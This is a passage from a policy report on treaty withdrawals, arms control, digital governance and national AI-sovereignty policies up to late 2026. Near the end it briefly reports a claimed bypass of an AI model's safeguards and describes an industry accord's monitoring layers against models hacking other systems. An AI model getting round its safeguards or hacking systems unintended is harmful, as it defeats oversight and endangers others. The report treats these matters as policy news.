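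The pandemic agreement of May 2025 may be an example of what the remaining states can gain when one withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that governments might not have reached a binding agreement of that scope with the United States in the negotiations, but that the agreement may cover less of the world because of its absence. It is hard to test whether that absence made the agreement possible, since the negotiations happened only once.

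Talks on AI are more likely to share the loss because they take place outside the treaties that the United States is leaving and involve many of the same governments.

### Whether the organisation survives

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used survival analysis to estimate how withdrawals change an organisation's risk of closing at a given time. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate how a treatment or an illness changes a patient's risk of dying. The data cover 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136, or about a quarter, closed. That share is well below the 39% in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, partly because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas do not count an organisation as closed when another body replaces or absorbs it.

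On average, a withdrawal did not measurably change an organisation's risk of closing, and only 7% of the closures followed a withdrawal. Withdrawals by several members in the same year made no clear difference either, but this result is less certain because an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose with the share of members leaving.

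Who leaves matters more. After a founding member announced its exit, the organization's estimated risk of closing in the following year was about five times as high, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 to 20 times. The exit may not be the cause. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

Withdrawal by an economically powerful state was associated with an organisation's survival. The researchers counted a state as powerful if it was in the top fifth by economic output or among the three largest economies in the organisation. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, only five later closed. One reason is that many of these states came back, sometimes after reforms. Another is that the remaining members sometimes gave more support. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization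 in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and these reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money.

Britain withdrew from the organisation in 2012, and eight more states, including Denmark, followed over the next five years. The organisation still exists, so it counts as a success in the survival analysis.

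The International Bauxite Association represented countries that mine the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, its largest producer with 30% of world output, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association could do little to influence the market without Australia, and it dissolved within a few years.

The results for founders and for powerful states both lose statistical significance when the researchers date each withdrawal by the year it took effect instead of the year it was announced. The two results also imply opposite predictions for the United States, which is often both a founder and the largest economy in the organisation.

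### Who fills the gap

In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) looked only at the United States and asked why some institutions cope with its departure better than others. His 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 cover treaties as well as organisations. They include cases when the United States stopped funding or supporting an institution without formally leaving it, such as its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001.

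He argues that an institution is more likely to hold up if other powerful states remain in it and are willing to lead, or if it has substantial authority of its own, such as precise rules and an independent staff. It is less likely to hold up if the problem cannot be solved without the United States, for instance because of its nuclear weapons or carbon emissions. His statistical analysis supports these expectations. The other parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change deepened its provisions after the first American exit, but Iran stopped complying with the nuclear agreement after the United States left.

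How well an AI body could function without the United States would depend on its task. One that collected accident reports could still do useful work. One that limited the largest training runs would face the same problem as the bauxite association without Australia, but more severely, because most of the computing power for such runs is in the United States.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier found that after many closures of international organisations, another body carries on the work. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the WTO replaced in 1995. States also move between organisations that both continue to exist. In 2004, 63% of the members of the Central European Free Trade Agreement left to join the European Union, and new members later took their places. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the Economic Community of West African States after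 it suspended them over military coups, and formed their own alliance. These cases support the view that cooperation is changing form, but the three Sahel governments were escaping pressure from their neighbours, so their new alliance is unlikely to constrain them as much.

An organisation can also survive but change its priorities. Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, reports that China has increased its staff in the UN system as the United States has stepped back, and has pressed harder to remove funding from the UN's human rights work. Other governments can resist, as they did in June 2026, when European and Latin American states, among others, saved a human rights post that China and Russia wanted to eliminate from the UN's new support office in Haiti. Survival analysis cannot detect such changes, because it records only whether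 an organisation still exists.

### How the public reacts

Withdrawal could also weaken cooperation by turning voters against it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who ran a survey experiment with American respondents, report that talk of leaving appeals to some groups of voters when politicians tie it to the national interest.

*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes an experiment by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate on whether news of a withdrawal changes opinions. In early January 2025, before President Trump's second inauguration, they showed each American participant one of three expert projections: that the United States would probably leave the Paris Agreement, that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those who read that it would probably leave supported the agreement less,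 especially if they were Republicans. Republicans in this group also became less supportive of international law in general.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January, and the researchers then questioned some of the same people again. Republicans' support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. This figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it compares two dates instead of randomly chosen groups, and the new administration took many other actions in those weeks that could have changed opinions.

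In Argentina, respondents read about a possible Argentine withdrawal, the American withdrawal, or only some background on the agreement. Reading about their own country leaving reduced support for the agreement and for international law. Reading about the American withdrawal slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement or international law. Arias and Bassan-Nygate conclude that a chain of withdrawals is unlikely. However, they asked Argentines about the agreement, not about the United States as a partner. People can keep supporting a treaty while losing trust in the country that left it, and Schmidt's results suggest that governments do this.

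### What carries over to AI

Although no binding worldwide treaty on AI exists, withdrawals from other agreements can still affect AI cooperation, because a government deciding whether to accept limits on its own AI industry has to judge whether the other parties will stay in the agreement. According to Schmidt, the government's own past experience with those parties matters most in that judgment. Nearly every government belongs to the World Health Organization and the UN climate convention, so nearly every possible partner in an AI agreement has direct experience of an American withdrawal.

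It is harder to say how much this would matter. A fall of 7.9% is small when spread over hundreds of ratifications, but an AI agreement might depend on two or three signatures. The average could reflect slight reluctance among all states or firm refusal by a few, and only firm refusal would be likely to prevent an agreement. Schmidt's figures also do not apply directly to a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. The Soviet offer to France in 1966 suggests that a rival outside the broken treaty may see an opportunity, but China was a party to many of the agreements that the United States has left.

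Cottiero thinks the current withdrawals will do more lasting harm than earlier ones. When the United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, it was trying to force reforms and signalled that it still supported the wider system. She attributes the current exits to general hostility to international organisations. The State Department has also cut staff and closed whole offices, so a later government would have fewer people with the expertise and contacts to negotiate. This is an expert's judgement that none of the statistical studies tests.

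Those studies are poorly suited to a state that leaves many bodies at once, as the United States plans to do with the 66 on its list. Schmidt's method relies on comparison with countries that the exit did not affect, and there are hardly any when a state leaves a treaty with almost universal membership. His estimate also cannot simply be multiplied by the number of exits, because other governments might treat six withdrawals as a single event or react far more strongly than they would to six separate ones.

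The survival analysis has a similar gap because it examines each organisation's losses separately. Denmark and Switzerland could pay more when one agency lost its American funding, but the same few governments would now have to rescue several agencies at once. Cottiero doubts that the European Union has the money or the diplomatic capacity to replace the United States, partly because it must also spend more on defence. Better evidence will take years, since repeating Schmidt's first study for the exits of 2026 would require ratification records up to 2032, and states often register treaties late.

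## How agreements on other technologies have fared

The studies of withdrawal cover treaties on every subject, from trade to human rights. Agreements on powerful technologies are a closer comparison for AI, and several came up for renewal or review in 2025 and 2026. They differ in what the parties promised, whether anyone can check compliance, and who decided the outcome. A few governments usually blocked what most others wanted on weapons, while most governments agreed on the internet and cybercrime.

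### The end of New START

New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and required each side to give the other data about its forces and admit the other's inspectors. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, 2026). The parties had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so it expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

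In September 2025, President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea, but that his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Both countries may therefore have kept to the limits for a time after the treaty expired. But either can now exceed them without breaking an agreement, and each depends on its own satellites and spies to find out whether the other has.

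The American government objected to the treaty itself. Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it "is being grossly violated", according to Sasipornkarn (2026), in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that it left out tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and which Russia has more of. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China because its stockpile is growing so quickly. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Rubio's remark and criticises it for repeating a demand that failed in 2020.

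The argument about China has some merit. Suppose a treaty limits two rivals to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and a third country, bound by no treaty, goes from 300 to 1,000. Each rival, with at most 1,550 warheads of its own, used to face up to 1,850 and now faces up to 2,550. A limit that seemed fair between two countries can become unacceptable to one of them when a third expands its arsenal, even if both have complied with it.

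The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not take part in negotiations at this stage and that the countries with the largest arsenals had to make cuts first, which left the United States and China waiting for each other. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if the United States began to deploy more warheads, Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster. The American demand that China take part may also have been less firm than Rubio's words suggest, since Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

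On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no limits or timetable. Putin said that the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

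The Arms Control Association's opinion article *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but far from sufficient. It points out that the three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with France and Britain since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and that all five signed a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022.

China gave one small sign that it might be more willing to negotiate. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that President Xi's remarks, which Xinhua released before the meeting, left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must cut deeply before it will negotiate. According to Trump, China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to the Chinese build-up. An omission from one speech and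 a president's recollection are weak evidence of a change in policy, but such a bargain would at least address the problem of the third country.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after three failed reviews

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Most of them promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which already had them, promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, but nobody inspects the other five to see whether they are disarming.

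About every five years, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it and try to agree on a final document. This requires consensus, which they last reached in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 also failed. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that three failures in a row had never happened before, though he thinks this conference came remarkably close to agreement.

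Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* said that the final obstacle to consensus at the conference was a sentence about Iran. They said the American delegation insisted on keeping the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to accept them, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption. In the closing session, the American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the text and that Iran had held the other members hostage, according to the United Nations' summary, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

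A consensus in May would have been a diplomatic success, but by then the text placed few new limits on the countries with nuclear weapons. Between the first draft and the last, the drafters cut it from 13 pages to eight. They removed or weakened passages on a successor to New START, on pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and on the expansion and modernisation of arsenals. They also dropped references to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to reducing the risks of combining these weapons with emerging technologies. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to eliminate specific commitments.

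The other parties did win one argument, when the large majority of states that favour the treaty banning nuclear tests stopped the United States from removing wording in support of it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of the conference on both the war with Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. The war may end before the next conference in 2031, but the nuclear powers' resistance began long before it.

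After the failure, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, pointed out that all of the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. The treaty still has almost universal membership, but its output has stopped.

The dispute over Iran may do more damage, because it concerns inspections. The United States says that Iran denies inspectors access and information while stockpiling uranium enriched beyond any civilian need. Iran says that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that were under international inspection. A government could conclude from the American account that a determined state can evade inspectors for years, or from the Iranian account that admitting inspectors does not protect a site from attack and that it is safer to keep them out. Either conclusion would make it harder to persuade a government to accept inspections of its data centres.

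### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for every party, including the most powerful states, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have introduced inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider verification again, along with other ways to strengthen the convention, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group did not agree on a verification system by then.

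Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is difficult even for governments that want to do it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a tank for growing bacteria fits inside an ordinary building and looks much the same whether it produces a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn a drug company's trade secrets. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States, which had rejected an earlier verification protocol, would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. Such a system would still need data from laboratories in other countries, and therefore those countries' consent.

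### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, and its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. A group of government experts had a three-year mandate to do preparatory work for a new instrument. It was to report to the convention's review conference at the end of 2026 and preferably finish a year earlier, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government statement.

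Expectations for the conference were mixed. In a joint appeal in August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that it "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But in March the chair of the expert talks had said that the Secretary-General's target of a treaty in 2026 would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026). Even finding a country willing to preside over the conference had been hard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* called this unsurprising, because some states had used procedural arguments at earlier meetings to prevent substantive debate.

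The same thing happened on the opening day, 16 November, when Russia held up the start of work in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Most governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but its figure includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

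The convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it changed during the final days. He favours a treaty, but his account of the texts is detailed:

| Time | Proposed task for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
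| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

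Løvold reports that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. That decision will again require consensus, so the countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

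Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That view is defensible, because the experts must now draft an instrument, and a draft can attract support. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both judgments depend on what one thinks would have happened otherwise. If the majority had insisted on the word "negotiate", the conference would probably have ended without an agreement, and supporters of a treaty might then have taken their proposal elsewhere.

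In 1997 a group of governments that had lost patience with the Geneva talks on landmines wrote their own treaty, which banned the mines completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Some governments now want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the existing talks, which could follow the same route and would bind only the states that wanted it. An agreement without the most powerful states avoids their veto, but its members may abandon it when one of those states threatens them.

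Voluntary statements on military AI have also lost support. At the summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the non-binding declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but not the United States or China.

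### Cybercrime, cyber security, digital trade and the internet

Governments found it easier to agree on digital matters. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a convention against cybercrime that Russia had proposed. Parties must make certain computer crimes illegal and help one another obtain electronic evidence. Russia, China, Britain and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use its rules on evidence to pursue their critics abroad. If these fears are justified, governments supported the convention partly because it gives them more power over other people and requires them to give up little.

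In July 2025 UN members also agreed by consensus to replace a series of temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. They did so even though many of them accuse each other of cyberattacks. States use the forum to continue discussing voluntary norms they had already accepted, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. It has no power to investigate an attack or say who was responsible.

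In December 2025, the General Assembly reviewed the UN's arrangements for internet governance and renewed them by consensus. It also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, where previously the forum had relied on mandates of five or ten years. Three weeks later, the United States put the UN department that houses the forum's staff on its list of 66 bodies, which may weaken the forum's finances.

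Since 1998, WTO members have agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films, but they have never made the ban permanent. Exporters of digital products benefit most, and India, South Africa and some other countries have objected that they lose revenue. In 2024, members set the ban to end at their next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, unless they agreed to extend it. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member could end the ban by blocking an extension.

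### Whether limits on powerful states fare worse

In these two years, agreements that help states coordinate or share benefits generally did better than agreements that would limit what the most powerful states may build. A plausible reason is that states have a stronger incentive to cheat on limits. If broadcasters in two neighbouring countries use the same frequency, they jam each other, so both countries gain by keeping to an agreed division. But under a limit on missiles, each side would be safest if it secretly built more while the other observed the limit. The parties therefore need a way to check compliance, and they need to believe that the limit will still suit them in ten years.

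But the agreements also differ in how much they ask of powerful states and in whether anyone can check:

| Agreement | What it asks of the most powerful states | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| New START, until 2026 | To keep deployed weapons below fixed numbers | Data exchanges and inspections, both suspended before the end |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | To pursue disarmament, with no numbers or dates | No inspection of disarmament |
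| Biological Weapons Convention | To give up the weapons entirely | No inspectors |
| Cybercrime convention | To pass criminal laws and share evidence | Each party sees whether others answer its requests |
| Global Mechanism on cyber security | To discuss voluntary norms | No agreed procedure |
| Ban on digital duties | To forgo some possible revenue | Companies notice when they have to pay a duty |
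| Internet Governance Forum | To take part in discussions | Nothing to check |

Most of the agreements that did well require little of their members. An agreement's success may therefore depend on how much it burdens powerful states, rather than on whether it coordinates or limits what states do. The WTO's appeals body served a coordinating agreement but could rule against any member, and the United States has disabled it. This suggests that powerful states resist outside authority over them even when the underlying rules bring them large benefits. The military AI declaration is evidence against this explanation, since it required almost nothing of its signatories and still lost the support of the United States and China.

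The clearest exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its ban covers the strongest states too, and its inspectors visit their chemical plants. Russia and the United States both destroyed their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished in 2023. Chemical weapons were probably easier to give up than most weapons, because they add little to the strength of a country that already has nuclear weapons and a modern air force. The leading governments do not believe that advanced AI would add so little to their strength.

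The Biological Weapons Convention has also lasted half a century, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party, so a treaty's survival does not show that its members are keeping to its limits. Countries may also keep to limits after a treaty ends, as Russia said it would with New START.

Powerful states can cooperate on limits that apply to others. The United States, Russia and China disagree about each other's arsenals, but all three want to prevent other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen they also agreed that the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. If this pattern extended to AI, the United States and China might find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and smaller states than on limiting their own systems.

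These cases don't amount to a statistical result, because there are only about a dozen and they made the news by reaching a decision or a crisis in these two years. Coordination that works without dispute, such as the allocation of radio frequencies, gets little attention, as do proposed limits that governments dropped before negotiations began. Some cases also fit either category. The ban on digital duties, for example, limits what governments may tax but also keeps a market open for everyone.

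The wars in Ukraine and Iran affected the talks on nuclear and autonomous weapons much more than those on the internet, so the comparison partly reflects when it was made. At the close of the nuclear conference, China's representative said that the arms control system "is not operating in a vacuum". But the wars cannot explain every failure, because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree in 2015, years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine or the war with Iran.

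New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty fared differently partly because of their terms on duration. New START had a final date, so it ended when the two governments did nothing. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it has remained in force through three failed conferences. Choosing between a fixed and an indefinite term would be harder for an agreement on AI. Either side could end a fixed-term agreement by refusing to renew it. But a permanent limit, for example on the computing power used to train a system, could soon become useless if developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with much less. The parties would need a way to update the technical limit without reopening the whole agreement, and if every update required consensus, any one party could block changes and leave the limit out of date.

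## Government policies that put national sovereignty first in AI

In talks on nuclear and autonomous weapons, powerful states resisted limits on what they may build. Governments now defend similar positions on AI in the name of sovereignty, but they use the word for two aims. The first is to refuse rules written by other states or international bodies, which narrows what an agreement on AI can contain. The second is to control the technology at home, so that no foreign company or government can cut off access to it. A government that builds its own AI may become another party the agreement needs, and it may also have more to contribute.

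### Refusing rules and seeking control

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, from data and skilled workers to the machines that train and run models. They propose two measures, each between 0 and 1. The first divides the computing power a country controls by all the computing power it uses, so a country that controls three of the ten units it uses scores 0.3. The second does the same for the most advanced models.

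Neither measure depends on a country's attitude to outside rules. A country could score 0.9 and still welcome foreign inspectors, or score 0.1 and vote against every UN text on AI. Singapore, for example, seeks some control without refusing cooperation. Its government developed SEA-LION, a set of models for South-East Asian languages, and worked with Rwanda to write a guide to AI for small states, which they presented at the UN in September 2024. The opposite combination is to reject worldwide rules but buy the technology from trusted suppliers, which is roughly what the United States now recommends to other countries.

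### The American refusal of outside rules

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, presented the American position at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He urged governments to reject global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, which in his view countries can do by building on American chips and models while keeping their sensitive data at home. To help buyers, the US government offered new financing, Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills and a fund at the World Bank, so it is willing to promote American AI through a global institution even though it opposes global rules for the technology.

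In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, turned this position into a doctrine that he calls "innovation sovereignty". In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments that each pay for a national model. Each competes with 39 others in a market too small to support it, and by the time they have copied the leading model, its developers have moved on. He concludes that a country is sovereign if it can contribute something new, and that it should specialise and trade with trusted partners for the rest. His main example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of the equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the networks.

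Helberg repeated the argument on 25 June at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative he designed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the same event that governments must "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in a new organisation that China has proposed.

Helberg's economic case is strong for a small country that wants to train a leading model from scratch. But many governments worry less about profits than about a supplier cutting them off. The 5G example does not address this worry, because no ally stopped selling equipment to the United States. When Helberg gave his speech, the American government was blocking foreign access to two of the most advanced American models.

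The administration also objects to foreign laws that affect American companies. In April 2026 Helberg attacked the European Union's technology rules, saying that the United States was "not willing to be politely silent" about them, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026). The European Union regards these rules as an exercise of its right to regulate its own market, so the two sides' claims to sovereignty conflict.

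At home, the government relies mainly on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials use a classified process to decide which new systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The White House had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The framework that puts the order into practice is confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Other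 governments can hardly adopt or link up with a procedure they cannot read.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new official name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

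1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

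The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, Mascellino notes. The four layers are substantial controls if the companies carry them out, and an international agreement could require much the same. But the auditors report to the company's board, so a foreign government will learn their findings only if the company or the White House chooses to share them.

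In December 2025, the US mission to the UN said that the United States "is not walking away from the multilateral system" (reproduced in Human Rights Voices, *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions*, 2025). The mission said it wanted a leaner UN that concentrates on peace and security, and that the organisation exists to help countries solve problems, "not to impose global governance". Less than three weeks later, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies.

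This reply is partly right. The United States has kept its seat in the UN and sent an official to the Geneva dialogue on AI in July 2026. Reform is also a legitimate aim, since many other governments complain about repetitive resolutions. But in the same statement, the mission lists at least 38 resolutions that it refused to negotiate and then voted against, and a government that wants to improve a text normally takes part in drafting it. In remarks quoted on an ICANN mailing list on internet policy, American diplomats also objected to the UN's voluntary development goals, saying that they promote "soft global governance that is inconsistent with U.S. sovereignty". A binding limit on AI would therefore face much stronger objections.

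### National control in Europe, India, the Gulf and China

Some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 projects to build AI under national control, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Some fear losing access to foreign models, others want to keep the profits at home, and many object to how those models treat their language or history. South Koreans, for example, were annoyed when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which their country controls, as disputed with Japan.

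The European Union has an executive vice-president for technological sovereignty and supports work on European cloud services. One project, Gaia-X, sets common rules under which European companies and public bodies can share data infrastructure. The Union is weak in computing. Three American companies hold two-thirds of the world's cloud market, and Europe has only part of the small share of AI computing power outside the United States and China. Its strength is ASML, which supplies lithography machines. European governments want shared rules as well as control. They have a binding AI law, and their representative at the Geneva dialogue called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

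India approved 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing, models and safety work. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, report that the mission's third tender added 3,850 graphics processors and 1,050 of Google's AI chips. India is therefore buying its national computing capacity from foreign chip designers. Another programme, Bhashini, collects data in Indian languages and builds translation tools. But as of November 2025, India had not released a foundation model built entirely at home. India requires companies to store some data in the country, yet it was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on common principles.

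The United Arab Emirates wants to become the first country with a fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Its institutions have released large models that anyone can download, including the 180-billion-parameter Falcon and a smaller Arabic model called Jais. The country also uses foreign technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, under an arrangement that includes an assurance agreement between the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft is also helping to build a cloud for Abu Dhabi's public services that keeps the data under local authority. Saudi Arabia is taking a similar approach with a state-backed company, Humain, and its own Arabic model.

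Of the countries that depend on foreign technology, China has gone furthest towards national control. It is second to the United States in computing power and notable models. It claimed sovereignty over the internet within its borders in a 2010 white paper. It still relies on American semiconductor technology, which American export controls restrict, so it has a strong reason to make its own chips. China is also founding the international organisation that Landau criticised. Its pursuit of national control therefore does not mean it rejects international rules, though it would prefer rules it has helped to write.

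### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a Commerce Department order placing export controls on two of its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls usually restrict sales of goods such as weapons and chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that these controls applied to the models everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

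An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Since the government's letter gave no details, outsiders had little basis for deciding between these accounts. Anthropic had earlier argued that Mythos was too dangerous for a broad release, and some commentators thought it was now facing the consequences of that argument, according to Fortune (2026).

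In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic accepted several security conditions, the German broadcaster DW reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The order came ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing of new models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers the order at odds with the policy of voluntary testing. Developers asked to take part in voluntary testing now know that the government can use export law if they refuse.

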